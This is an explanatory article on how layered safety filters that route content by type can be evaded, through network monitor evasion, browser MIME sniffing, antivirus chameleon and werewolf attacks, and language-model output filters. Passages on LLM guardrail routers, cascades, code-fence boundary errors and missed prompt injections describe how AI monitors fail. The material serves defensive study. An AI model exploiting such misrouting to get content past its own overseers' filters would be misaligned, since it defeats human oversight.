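# Format-based routing in layered safety filters: how sorting content by type creates a weakness

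## How safety filters sort content by format

A safety filter is software that checks content before it reaches the person or program that will use it. Email services scan attachments for malware, companies scan web traffic for attacks, and the firms that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, scan the models' output for material such as weapons instructions. Most of these filters run more than one check. A layered output filter applies several checks, in sequence or in parallel, to whatever a system is about to deliver.

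Many layered filters first identify the type of content, such as a PDF, an image, a program or ordinary prose, and then pass it to a check built for that type. Sorting first uses little computing power and lets each check specialise. It also makes every check depend on the sorting step, which is easy to overlook. If that step mistakes a program for prose, the program never reaches the malware scanner, however good the scanner is. The same weakness has appeared in network monitors, browsers, antivirus scanners, email and, in the last few years, filters on language-model output.

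### From arrival to delivery

The basic design has four steps. Content arrives as a sequence of bytes or characters. A router infers the content's format and chooses which detector will examine it. The detector, which often handles only one format, checks whether the content is harmful. Content that passes goes on to the consumer, meaning the browser, operating system, application or person that finally interprets it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes Gmail's attachment scanner, which follows this design but runs a quick check for known malware before the router.

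A file usually carries some label, such as the extension on its name, but Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magika* that labels can be lost when people copy or send a file, and that anyone can fake them. So most routers do some content sniffing, which means they guess the type from the bytes instead of trusting the label. The `file` command in Bell Labs' Unix did this more than fifty years ago. Most tools since then have relied on hand-written patterns, but newer ones learn the patterns from millions of examples.

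Many binary formats begin with a distinctive header. Text formats often have nothing of the kind, and pattern-based tools do relatively poorly on them, according to *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026). Even Magika, the learned tool that Fratantonio and colleagues built at Google, scored 100% on PDF files but 92% on files of Markdown, a text format. (The measure, F1, combines how many files of a type the tool finds with how often it is right when it names that type.)

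Jana and Shmatikov explained in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012) that an antivirus scanner's guess about a file's type determines how it parses the file, for instance whether it unpacks an archive or looks for macros in a document. The guess also determines which subset of known virus signatures the scanner compares with the file. A wrong guess can therefore make the scanner both parse the file incorrectly and check it against the wrong signatures.

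When someone opens a file, the operating system and the application determine its type by their own rules, which may differ from the filter's. Jana and Shmatikov call this difference a "semantic gap". To close it, a filter would have to predict how every downstream program will treat every file.

### Why designers route anyway

The main objection to running every detector on all content, instead of sorting it first, is the computing resources and money required. Antivirus services have specialised scanners for binaries, scripts and PDFs, which Fratantonio and colleagues describe as too resource-intensive to run on all samples. Even a fairly light check becomes expensive at high volume. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web requests for attacks, estimates the yearly cost of screening every request, at a volume of ten million a day, as roughly $93,000 with the model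 Jev and $614,000 with Clef.

Speed matters too, because users wait while the filter works. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that checks every request to an AI agent and every response from it, with a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. Running a slow specialist filter on every item would miss a target like that.

Sorting by format can also make detection more accurate. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) notes that a detector that knows the format can extract the most telling features and ignore bytes that an attacker could change at will. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for language-model filters, using five small specialist models and a router trained to choose among them. The router sorts by topic of threat, such as cybersecurity or physical harm, rather than by format,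 but the structure is the same. The specialist in agent safety scored 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general model of the same size, and the specialist in physical harm scored 78.6, compared with 73.1. The specialist in non-violent misconduct scored slightly lower than the general model, at 81.5 compared with 82.6.

Those gains shrink considerably once the parts work together. The largest version of the full system scored 71.0 at naming the category of harm, against 70.5 for the best single model, and the two kinds of design did equally well at telling safe from unsafe content. When Mo and colleagues kept the same five specialist detectors but swapped in a simpler router that looks up similar past examples, the category score fell to 48.6, even though nobody was trying to fool the router.

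Routing also reduces false positives, the harmless items that a filter wrongly flags. Suppose five detectors each flag 1% of harmless items, independently. A filter that sends each item to one detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, while one that runs all five and blocks on any alarm flags about 4.9%. For a service handling a million harmless items a day, that means about 49,000 mistakes instead of 10,000. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate often decides whether a company can leave a filter switched on.

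### Three ways the sorting fails

The simplest failure is type confusion, in which the filter treats content as one type and the recipient's software treats it as another. For example, the router may label a file an image and send it to the image detector, but the recipient's computer runs it as a program. Fratantonio and colleagues define evasion of a file-type tool as a case where the tool infers the wrong type and the intended application can still process the contents correctly. The second condition matters because a file too mangled for any application to open does no harm. A polyglot is a single file that is valid in two or more formats, so a label that names one format can be correct but incomplete. Koch and colleagues warn that if the router reports only one of the formats, the file may never reach the detectors for the others.

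An adversary can also get harmful content past the filters by dividing it so that no single check covers the whole. Each detector may then correctly classify its own piece as harmless. Attackers have long split malware across several network packets for this reason. A router can cause the same problem without an adversary if it sends the code in a document to one detector and the surrounding explanation to another, because neither detector checks the two together.

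A filter can also fail by misjudging where one type of content ends and another begins. A single item often holds two types, such as a web page with a script in it or a chatbot's answer with a program in the middle. Markdown, a plain text format for writing structured documents (MacFarlane, 2024, *CommonMark Spec*), marks headings, lists and code with ordinary punctuation. A code fence is a line of at least three backticks or tildes that opens a block of code, and a similar line closes it. Some language-model filters find code by looking for these fences, so an error about where a fenced block ends sends code to a prose detector or prose to a code detector.

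Boundary errors often come from a parsing mismatch. Unlike in type confusion, the filter and the consumer treat the content as the same type but parse its structure differently. Markdown is prone to this because its original description left many questions open, and implementations "have diverged considerably", as MacFarlane puts it. The differences can go unnoticed because nothing in Markdown counts as a syntax error. A filter and a chat window can both parse an answer as Markdown but identify different lines as code.

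Jana and Shmatikov called attacks that exploit type confusion "chameleon attacks" and those that exploit parsing mismatches "werewolf attacks". The names stuck, though others are in use. The slides for *Fearsome File Formats*, a 2024 talk from the German hackers' association CCC, list "parser differentials" as another term for werewolves.

In both problems, the harmful content itself is undisguised. The attacks that Jana and Shmatikov studied changed only a file's metadata, the information about its type and layout. Malware authors also disguise malicious code, by encrypting or rewriting it until scanners no longer recognise it. A better detector may recognise disguised code, but it doesn't help if the filter sends the file to a different detector.

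### What misrouting costs

A small calculation shows how much depends on the router. Let $d$ be the share of harmful items that the right detector catches, $w$ the share that the wrong detector catches, and $a$ the share of harmful items that the router sends to the right place. The share caught overall is

$$C = a\,d + (1-a)\,w.$$

Suppose the right detector catches 95% of harmful items, the wrong one catches 10%, and the router chooses correctly 99% of the time. Then $C = 0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.10$, or 94.15%, which is less than one percentage point below the result with perfect routing. If an adversary learns to cause misrouting 90% of the time, $C$ falls to $0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.10$, or 18.5%, even though the detectors haven't changed.

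How bad this gets depends mostly on $w$. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors.

| Right detector catches | Wrong detector catches | Caught, router right 99% of the time | Caught, router right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (invented) | 10% (invented) | 94.15% | 18.5% |
| 99% (invented) | 10% (invented) | 98.11% | 18.9% |
| 95% (invented) | 0% (invented) | 94.05% | 9.5% |
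| 85% (measured) | 54% (measured) | 84.69% | 57.1% |

In the second row, the company responds to the attack by improving its detector and gains 0.4 of a percentage point. In the third row, no working detector checks the misrouted items. This can happen by design. The router of Mo and colleagues has a "null route" that lets apparently harmless conversations skip every specialist, and the system then reports them as safe.

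The last row uses measured rates from *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta. The classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless items. It flagged only 54% of instructions planted in an AI agent's data to hijack it, while wrongly blocking 10% of harmless items. The comparison is loose because these are two kinds of harm, not two file formats. Still, it suggests that the wrong detector may catch much more than 10% of harmful content when both kinds of content are text it can read. A scanner for Windows programs that receives a PDF would probably do worse.

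The figure that matters for security is $a$ for harmful items, measured while someone is trying to lower it. Accuracy on ordinary traffic does not measure this. The 99% in the example is an average over files that nobody designed to confuse the router, while an adversary picks files that do confuse it. If one item in a thousand is harmful, a router can misroute every harmful item and still score 99.9% by routing everything else correctly.

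### Routers and cascades

A cascade is the other common way to save money on detectors. It runs a check that uses little compute on all content and passes suspicious items to a check that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images, where a first layer that used little compute rejected the vast majority of negatives and left the heavier computation for ambiguous cases.

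*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) formally distinguishes flat routers from cascades. A flat router is a function $r: \mathcal{X} \to \{1, \dots, T\}$ that processes the input once and picks one of $T$ classifiers. A cascade has a rule $d_t$ at each stage $t$ before the last. If $d_t = 0$, the process stops with the current classifier's answer, and if $d_t = 1$, it gathers more information and moves on to a stronger classifier. If a flat router picks the wrong classifier, no other classifier runs, whereas a cascade gives every input at least one general check, whatever its format.

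Cascades also treat false positives differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built at Anthropic to screen conversations with its Claude models. Items that the first stage flags go to the second stage instead of being refused immediately, so the first stage can tolerate more false positives. It passes on about 10% of traffic. Since it uses about a third as much compute as the second stage, the pair uses roughly 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything (a third plus a tenth). A later version, whose first stage uses even less compute, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the company's earlier system.

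But the second stage of a cascade never examines what the first stage clears, so the whole system can catch no more than the first stage passes on. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this limit for a system that detects overlays on web pages. When the first stage forwarded 98.9% of pages, it kept every true overlay but saved the second stage almost no work. When it forwarded 46.7%, it kept only 69% of the true overlays.

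The loss can be far worse for content absent from the first stage's training. *Escalate or Close* tested cascades on path traversal, a family of web attacks left out of training. Jev alone escalated 99% of these attacks for closer inspection. When a small language model came first and forwarded a fifth of traffic, the figure was 79%. With a simpler first-stage model based on short character sequences, it was 19%, about the same as for the invented router under attack.

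The best first stage for path traversal was a set of rules that ranks requests by how unusual they are and was trained on no attack data. With these rules as the first stage, the cascade escalated 97% of path traversal attacks and at least 89% of every attack family left out of training. It escalated 73% of a set of recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone, and only 29% of the authentication bypasses (ways around a login). The rules gave 80% of those bypasses an anomaly score of zero, the same as most harmless requests.

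## Network monitors and web browsers, 1998–2012

Computers split messages into packets to send them over the internet, and the receiving computer puts them back together. A network intrusion detection system copies the packets passing over a network, reassembles them and searches the result for known attacks. This monitor runs on a separate machine, often at a different point on the network from the computers it protects, so it has to predict how each of them will handle the same packets. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that attackers can make these predictions fail.

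"Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service: Eluding Network Intrusion Detection" (1998) describes two ways to hide an attack from a network monitor. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving computer rejects, so the monitor's copy of the message contains extra data. If the monitor is searching for the word ATTACK, one extra letter in the middle is enough to hide it. In an evasion attack, the receiving computer accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor's copy has a gap. Making the monitor stricter about which packets it accepts reduces insertion but makes evasion easier, and making it more lenient does the opposite.

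Both failures are parsing mismatches, and some of these mismatches come from ordinary differences between operating systems. Routers can split a large packet into fragments, and two fragments can contain different data for the same part of the message. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first. Linux, 4.4BSD, HP-UX 9.01 and Irix 5.3 replaced the older data with the newer data in one kind of overlap. A Windows machine and a Linux machine could therefore rebuild different messages from the same fragments, and a monitor that applied one rule to both would rebuild the wrong message for one of them.

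Other mismatches depend on the route. Each packet carries a counter, the time to live, which limits how many routers may forward it. A packet can reach the monitor but expire before it reaches its destination, and the monitor can't detect this without information about the network's layout. Ptacek and Newsham called a problem ambiguous if the packet alone doesn't contain enough information to resolve it. Of the nine ambiguities they listed, six depended on the destination's operating system, one on its configuration and two on the layout of the network.

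Ptacek and Newsham (1998) tested four of the most popular monitors on the market, and all four were vulnerable to every attack. This was partly because the products were poorly made. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) later noted in *Network Intrusion Detection* that none of the four correctly reassembled fragments, which a vendor could fix with better programming. Ambiguities in the traffic were a more lasting problem, because a monitor could not resolve them by reading the packets more carefully.

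### Rewriting traffic before inspection

Handley and colleagues proposed removing the ambiguities instead of predicting how each computer would resolve them. Their traffic normaliser sits in the path of traffic into a site and rewrites packets before the monitor or the destination receives them. For example, it reassembles fragments and resolves any overlap, so the monitor and the destination receive the same bytes. Handley and colleagues went through the packet header field by field, looking for ambiguities, and arrived at more than 70 normalisations.

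Some of a normaliser's changes to traffic are harmless. It can clear padding that every computer ignores, and Handley and colleagues list the effect of that change on the protocol as "none". Other changes interfere with features that legitimate senders use. Raising a low time to live ensures that a packet which reaches the monitor also reaches its destination, but the counter exists to stop packets from circulating forever, and a packet looping through the normaliser would never expire. Clearing the "don't fragment" flag lets routers split packets that the sender wanted to keep whole, which can disrupt attempts to find the largest packet size that a route can carry.

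The normaliser also needs memory to store fragments until the rest arrive. An attacker can try to exhaust that memory by sending many incomplete packets. When the normaliser restarts, it has no record of the connections already under way, a difficulty the paper calls "cold start".

Speed was less of an obstacle. Handley and colleagues' program, norm, handled 100,000 packets a second when copying traffic from one part of a computer's memory to another. They estimated from this test, rather than from measurements on a live link, that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions, even during a flood of small packets.

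A 2007 post to an intrusion-detection mailing list, in the SecLists archive, mentions three alternatives that leave the traffic unchanged. Operators can record how each computer on their network behaves and have the monitor imitate it, or the protected computers can report to the monitor what they received. The monitor can also analyse every possible interpretation at once, but the post describes this option as "fundamentally limited". A likely reason is that the number of interpretations multiplies with each ambiguity. Ten independent ambiguities with two readings each would give the monitor 1,024 versions of a message to examine.

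### Why browsers guessed

Web browsers have a related problem with whole files. A web server normally sends each file with a Content-Type header, a label that gives the file's MIME type, such as `image/gif` for a GIF picture or `text/html` for a web page. The browser uses the type to decide how to display the file. But Caballero Bayerri (2010) reported in *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis* that about 1% of responses had a missing or wrong label.

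Server software caused some of the errors. Older installations of Apache, a widely used web server, had a bug that made them label files of unrecognised types as plain text. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, the standard that now covers guessing by browsers, still contains a special rule for this bug. (WHATWG is a standards group whose members are Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft.)

Once one vendor introduced content sniffing, the others had to follow or risk losing users to a browser that displayed mislabelled pages correctly. With no specification to work from, each vendor reverse-engineered its competitors' rules imperfectly, and the browsers ended up guessing content types differently.

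Browsers also sniffed files that servers had already labelled. Stanford's *Content Sniffing Data* (2008) breaks down by label the responses that were eligible for one browser's sniffer. Only 14% had no label, while about 33% were labelled as plain text, 40% had one of two XML labels, and 13% were labelled as generic binary data. The data doesn't record what share of all web traffic these responses made up.

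### An image to the site, a web page to the browser

The security problem arises because browsers give different types of content different privileges. A web page can contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser with the authority of the site that served the page. If the visitor is logged in to that site, a script can read private data or act on the visitor's behalf. An ordinary GIF image can do none of this. Attackers therefore try to get their own scripts served from someone else's site, which is called cross-site scripting.

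Suppose a site lets users upload pictures. Its upload filter inspects a file, identifies it as a GIF and stores it with that label. When another user opens the picture, the browser's sniffer may override the label and classify the file as a web page. The browser then runs any scripts inside it as if the site's owner had written them. This is type confusion between the upload filter and the browser.

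Many formats have room for comments or other metadata, so a file can follow the rules of such a format while also containing the text of a web page. Caballero Bayerri calls these files chameleons. His main example is HotCRP, software that academic conferences use to manage paper submissions. HotCRP accepted papers in PDF or PostScript, a format for printed documents, and checked only the first five bytes of each file. A dishonest author could submit a paper that passed this check but was treated as a web page by Internet Explorer 7. When a reviewer opened it, the page could submit a glowing review of the paper from the reviewer's account.

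Wikipedia's more elaborate filter also failed. The site's developers knew about these attacks and ran three checks on every upload. The first compared the file with a list of permitted types, but its test for a GIF was looser than the browser's. The second searched the first 1,024 bytes for HTML tags (the markup of web pages), but its list of forbidden tags contained only 8 of the 33 that mattered. The third searched for scripts but missed some ways of including them.

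Wikipedia limited the damage by serving uploads from a separate domain, where a script had no access to a reader's Wikipedia account. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, did not do this by default, and more than 750 other English-language sites used it. The developers improved the filter after the researchers reported the problem.

### How the 2009 study modelled the browsers

Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song studied these attacks systematically in *Secure Content Sniffing for Web Browsers* (2009). They built models of the sniffers in Internet Explorer 7, Safari 3.1, Firefox 3 and Google Chrome. They could read the source code for Firefox and Chrome, but the sniffers in Internet Explorer and Safari were secret, so they had to work out those rules from the compiled programs.

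Caballero Bayerri describes how the researchers ran the browser's sniffer on an ordinary file and recorded every condition the file satisfied, such as "the first byte is G". They then reversed one condition and used a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints, to produce a file that would take the other branch. They ran the sniffer on the new file, which revealed more conditions, and repeated the process for six hours from each of seven starting files.

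The researchers found 1,558 distinct paths through Safari's sniffer, of which 12.4% classified the content as HTML, and 948 through Internet Explorer's, of which 8.6% did. Internet Explorer's sniffer was much more complicated, with signatures for 32 types compared with Safari's 10, and an average of 212 branches per path compared with 12. Sniffers spend much of their time comparing strings of text, and 61.6% of the conditions in a byte-by-byte analysis of Safari came from inside routine string functions. The researchers made the search practical by treating each of those functions as a single step.

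Let $M_{\text{html}}(x)$ be true if file $x$ satisfies the conditions on any path that ends in HTML, and let $M_{\text{accept}}(x)$ be true if a site's upload filter accepts $x$. An attack file is then any $x$ for which

$$M_{\text{accept}}(x) \wedge M_{\text{html}}(x)$$

is true, and the solver can search for one automatically.

The upload filters came from HotCRP and MediaWiki. MediaWiki detected file types with PHP functions that used the signatures of the Unix `file` command, so any other site that used the same functions could have the same weakness. The researchers wrote models of both filters by hand.

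The solver found chameleons against the `file` signatures in six file types for Internet Explorer 7 and six for Safari 3.1. Song lists seven types in total in *WebBlaze*. PostScript, AIFF audio, GIF, TIFF and MPEG video worked against both browsers, XML only against Internet Explorer, and PNG only against Safari. The solver also found chameleons against HotCRP's filter in both permitted formats for Internet Explorer, but none for Safari.

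The positive results are strong evidence because the solver produced an actual file each time, and the researchers confirmed complete attacks on local copies of HotCRP and MediaWiki. The zero for Safari is weaker evidence because six hours of exploration may not reach every path in a sniffer, and the solver can't find an attack that depends on a path missing from the model. The figures count vulnerable file types, not vulnerable sites or victims.

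### Two rules for safer guessing

The simplest repair would be for browsers to stop guessing. Song estimates that they would then fail to display about 1% of HTTP responses properly. A single web page can require dozens of responses, so if errors were independent, a page that loaded 50 files would have about a 39% chance of including at least one mislabeled file. In reality errors cluster on badly configured servers, so fewer pages would break, but those pages might break completely. Users would also blame the browser, since a site that works in Internet Explorer and fails in Firefox is, in the words of Song's slides, "Firefox's problem".

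Barth, Caballero and Song instead proposed two rules for guessing a file's type safely. The first is to avoid privilege escalation. A browser may correct a file's label but must never treat the file as a type with more privileges than the declared one. It may treat a file labelled GIF as a PNG, because neither can run scripts in the site's name, but not as a web page, which can.

That rule protects only sites that label their uploads, because a file with no label has no declared type to compare with the guess. The second rule covers unlabeled files by requiring prefix-disjoint signatures. A signature here is a sequence of bytes that a file must begin with, and no signature for one type may be a prefix of a signature for another.

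If two signatures match the same file, each is equal to the file's opening bytes, so the shorter one must be a prefix of the longer one. If no signature is a prefix of another, then no file can match two of them. A site that finds a GIF signature in the opening bytes of an upload can then be sure that a browser using the same rule won't find an HTML signature there. Sites couldn't be sure of this with Internet Explorer 7, because it looked for HTML tags anywhere in the first 256 bytes, well past the point where many upload filters stopped checking.

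The guarantee depends on the site's filter as well as the browser. Some signatures in the `file` command looked for bytes further into the file, so the opening bytes could match something else. For uploads of those types, a site still has to send a label and rely on the first rule. Jana and Shmatikov later argued that the prefix rule does not carry over to malware scanners.

### From the study to a standard

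Google adopted both rules in Chrome. Microsoft adopted part of the first in Internet Explorer 8, which stopped turning files labelled as images into web pages. The working group for HTML5, the new version of the web's page format, also adopted the principles.

The source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, includes a survey of how other browsers of the time handled labels on web pages. All of them displayed an unlabeled web page as a web page, and Chromium's *mime_sniffer.cc* does the same. If the page was labeled as plain text, Internet Explorer 7 still displayed it as a web page. Firefox 2 displayed it as text, as did Safari 3 unless the address had an HTML extension. An older copy of the file at Google refers to a "don't detect dangerous mime types" rule and describes its own definition of HTML as much stricter than Internet Explorer's.

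Site owners needed protection until their visitors upgraded their browsers. *Mime sniffing* (2009), a note by a Chromium developer, warned that browsers could treat even valid PNG images as web pages. It recommended serving uploads from a different origin (roughly, a different domain) or telling the browser to download rather than display them. Sites could also convert uploaded pictures, for instance from PNG to JPEG, which rewrites the file much as a traffic normaliser rewrites packets.

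Microsoft added a more direct option to Internet Explorer, letting a site send the header `X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff` to instruct the browser to follow the declared type. Other browsers later adopted the header, and its uses have grown. According to the security firm Coalfire, it can prevent a browser from running a file labelled as plain text when a page loads that file as a script.

The general rules took longer to settle. Barth wrote them up as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and WHATWG later maintained them as the MIME Sniffing Standard.

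| Type the server declares | Types the browser may choose | With nosniff |
|---|---|---|
| HTML or XML | The declared type | The same |
| None, or a placeholder such as `unknown/unknown` | Any type it recognises, including HTML | Any type it recognises except HTML, XML and PDF |
| Plain text, in one of the four forms that buggy Apache servers sent | Plain text or generic binary data | Plain text |
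| A supported image type | Any recognised image type | The declared type |
| A supported audio or video type | Any recognised audio or video type | The declared type |
| Anything else | The declared type | The same |

Both rules from the 2009 study appear in the WHATWG standard. A browser may reclassify a file labelled as an image only as another type of image, and a file wrongly labelled as text only as binary data. It may guess HTML only if the server gave no usable type and the file begins, after any blank space, with one of 17 patterns. WHATWG also warns browser makers against adding patterns for types already in its table, because a new pattern could reintroduce privilege escalation.

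Site owners are most likely to misunderstand the second row. Even with nosniff, a browser guesses the content type when the label is missing, but it is not allowed to choose a type that can run scripts.

Some participants wanted to go further. In May 2009 Larry Masinter of Adobe asked for the method behind the study's figures so that others could monitor bad labels and perhaps one day remove sniffing. Barth (2009) referred him to the published paper. In a later discussion (IETF, *mimesniff feedback, part 2*), a participant suggested treating guessed content as coming from a separate site, which would cut it off from the user's account. The reply was that this would not stop every attack and was "not going to happen".

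Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, argued in 2014 that nearly every attempt by browsers to second-guess declared types had created hard-to-fix security problems. He also identified a limit on any sniffing algorithm. Some formats have no distinctive signature, and a user who controls text in such a file may be able to forge the signature of another format. Hickson, who maintained earlier versions of the sniffing standard, agreed and replied that a browser would have to check the declared type first.

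### What remains unfixed

The standard doesn't specify what a browser should do with an unlabeled script or style sheet (a file that controls a page's appearance). It says browsers should examine the first 1,445 bytes of a file, but allows them to decide its type from fewer if the connection is slow, so a browser could in principle classify the same file differently on different days.

Browsers also still disagree about how to display unlabelled files. The security blogger aszx87410 opened the same unlabelled file in two browsers, using an address ending in `.html`. One displayed it as plain text, but Firefox displayed it as a web page, apparently because Firefox considers the extension in the address. Under the standard, browsers should ignore extensions for files sent over the web. A site owner who tests unlabelled uploads in only one browser could therefore miss that another browser displays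 them as web pages.

Some servers also guess content types. Hanno Böck's talk *Don't Sniff the MIME* describes an old Apache module that examines the first bytes of a response to choose the type it declares. In his example, a program included part of the requested address in its response. This should have been harmless because the response was not a web page, but the module labelled it as one. The nosniff header doesn't help because it makes the browser use the module's wrong label.

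The standard library of the programming language Go (2011) includes a function that applies the WHATWG algorithm on the server. It reads at most 512 bytes, about a third of what the standard specifies for browsers, so two programs that follow the same algorithm can still classify the same long file differently, one as text and the other as binary data.

Researchers have also found attacks that target formats other than HTML. *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* (2016) examined attacks in which the browser treats a response as a PDF, which can expose data from other sites.

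HotCRP versions from October 2025 to January 2026 had another vulnerability of this kind, though it did not depend on browsers guessing a file's type. The software was supposed to let browsers display only plain text, PDFs and three image formats, and to make them download everything else. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5496* (2026) reports that a flaw allowed browsers to display any uploaded document. Scripts in uploaded web pages or SVG images could then run with the viewer's HotCRP credentials. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-25156* (2026) reports that upload fields restricted to PDFs were not vulnerable, and that a search of documents on hotcrp.com found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

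## Antivirus scanners and file types, 2012

By 2012 many organisations were scanning files for viruses on mail servers, at the edge of their networks or in the cloud, as well as on each computer. One central scanner can protect many machines and is easier to maintain. But it doesn't open files the way a recipient would, so, like the network monitors of the 1990s, it has to predict what software on other machines will do with them. Jana and Shmatikov, at the University of Texas at Austin, looked for files that make this prediction fail and found some for every scanner they tested.

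### How an early mistake spreads

The scanners in the study work in four steps. A scanner infers the file's type, parses the file accordingly, picks out the parts worth scanning, and compares them with the virus signatures for that type. Parsing may mean extracting the contents of an archive or stripping irrelevant white space from a web page. In a Word document, the parts worth scanning are mainly the macros, which are small programs stored in the document. A Linux program's code can be spread across several sections, which the scanner has to join before searching them.

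An error in the first step therefore affects every later step. If a scanner misidentifies an archive as a picture, it never extracts the infected program inside, so it can report the archive as clean even if its database contains that exact virus. ClamAV, an open-source scanner whose code Jana and Shmatikov could read, skipped certain audio and video formats because no major virus affected them, so it also skipped any file it misidentified as one of those formats.

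A scanner that misidentifies a file's type can still catch a virus in it. Some scanners search a file of unrecognised type as one undivided block, which can be enough to find the virus. The signatures for the wrong type may also happen to include the one that matches the virus.

All 36 scanners ignored file extensions and inferred a file's type from its contents. ClamAV compared the contents with a list of type signatures in a fixed order and usually stopped at the first match, so the order of the list determined how it classified a file that matched two entries. Jana and Shmatikov found 12 pairs of types for which a file could carry both signatures, open normally as one type and pass through ClamAV as the other.

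Chameleon attacks exploit type confusion in this first step, and werewolf attacks exploit parsing mismatches in the second, though the two categories overlap somewhat. For example, one test file was valid as two kinds of archive. Jana and Shmatikov classified it as a werewolf attack, although the scanner and the recipient could also treat it as different types. Twenty of the 36 scanners missed the virus in it.

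### Testing 36 scanners

Jana and Shmatikov ran their tests on VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with many antivirus products. Of its 43 products, 36 stayed available throughout the tests. VirusTotal ran the command-line version of each product with every detection method switched on, which is close to how a scanner on a mail server operates. Where they could, Jana and Shmatikov also confirmed the attacks against the versions sold for individual computers.

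The researchers chose five simple, well-known viruses. One was EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus companies use for testing. Two others infected Linux programs, one infected Windows programs and one lived in Word macros. The researchers left the malicious code unchanged, which made the test easy for the scanners. A product that misses an exact copy of a basic virus is unlikely to do better with sophisticated malware wrapped the same way.

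An attack counted as a success if the scanner detected the virus in the original file but missed it in the modified one, and at least one real application could still open or run the modified file. The last condition excluded files that evaded a scanner only because they were too damaged to work.

Jana and Shmatikov found some attacks by hand and others with a differential fuzzer, a program that makes small changes to a file and looks for any that two other programs handle differently. The fuzzer first changed a clean file and checked that the application still accepted it. It then made the same change to an infected file and submitted that to the scanners. Starting with the clean file meant the researchers didn't have to set up an isolated computer for every attempt.

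The fuzzer covered only three formats and made one small change to one header field at a time. It still found flaws in 21 scanners and accounted for 16 of the paper's 45 attacks. Such a simple search would have found little if the flaws had been rare.

### What got through

Of the 45 attacks, 21 were chameleons and 24 were werewolves. The count leaves out a few that the researchers tried only on ClamAV.

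| Type of file | Chameleon attacks | Scanners each one fooled | Werewolf attacks | Scanners each one fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR archive | 10 | 2 to 16 | 2 | 29 and 35 |
| Compressed TAR archive | 0 | – | 2 | 8 and 20 |
| ZIP archive | 0 | – | 2 | 12 and 20 |
| RAR archive | 1 | 36 | 0 | – |
| Microsoft CAB archive | 0 | – | 7 | 2 to 14 |
| Linux program | 3 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 4 to 14 |
| Windows program | 5 | 4 or 5 | 1 | 2 |
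| Word document | 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 | – |
| Windows help file | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |

All 36 scanners were vulnerable to both classes of attack, but the median attack worked on only five of them.

For some products, the finding about chameleons depends on a single attack, in which a RAR archive passes for a Windows program. The software that unpacks RAR archives can repair such a file, and none of the scanners found the virus inside. In the paper's list of affected products, this is the only chameleon attack recorded against five of them, including AVG and two versions of Avast. (The list omits three scanners for this attack, but the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2012) names all 36.)

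The ten chameleon attacks with TAR archives may overstate the danger from real viruses. All ten used EICAR, and ClamAV looked for EICAR only at the very start of a file, so it couldn't find it in an archive it had failed to unpack. ClamAV might have found a different virus by searching the whole file. The attacks on programs and Word documents used other viruses, so this doubt doesn't apply to them.

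Jana and Shmatikov also tested their attacks on Gmail, long before Google gave it a machine-learned router. Two chameleons and one werewolf got through even though the researchers didn't know which scanner Gmail used, so an attacker could succeed without that knowledge. They don't report how many attacks they tried there, so the scanner's failure rate can't be calculated. The study also didn't measure how often criminals used such files.

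### Why the browser rule does not carry over

Barth, Caballero and Song had protected browsers from ambiguous files by requiring that no type's opening signature be a prefix of another's. The rule works if each format starts with distinctive bytes, but Jana and Shmatikov object that many formats a malware scanner handles do not. A valid TAR archive can contain anything in its first 254 bytes, including the opening signature of another format, and a ZIP archive can start with arbitrary data.

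A scanner that finds a picture's signature at the start of a file can't conclude that the file is only a picture, because it may also be an archive whose first few bytes match that signature. One format that allows this is enough to make signatures less reliable for the others. A browser can avoid the problem by refusing to treat a file with a picture's signature as a web page, but a scanner can't control which program the recipient will use.

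### One scanner, many applications

A scanner could counter werewolf attacks by parsing each file exactly as the recipient's application does. Jana and Shmatikov's main theoretical argument is that a scanner protecting many machines needs far more than one such parser.

Let $S$ be the set of files that follow a format's specification. An application that kept strictly to the specification would report an error for every other file. Real applications try to open damaged files, because users want them to. Let $M_i$ be the set of malformed files that application $i$ opens, and let $r_i(x)$ be what it extracts from file $x$. If the protected machines use applications 1 to $n$, the scanner has to handle every malformed file in

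$$M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \dots \cup M_n.$$

For each of those files, it has to check every result that some application would produce:

$$R(x) = \{\, r_i(x) : x \in M_i \,\}.$$

The scanner can safely stop processing a file only if the file is outside both $S$ and this union, because no application will open such a file.

Suppose part of an archive is damaged. One program does not open the archive, a second extracts only the undamaged files, and a third repairs the damage and extracts everything. A scanner that imitates the second program will miss a virus in the part that only the third can recover. Installing another program on a protected machine can add to the files the scanner must check and the ways it must read them, but can never reduce either.

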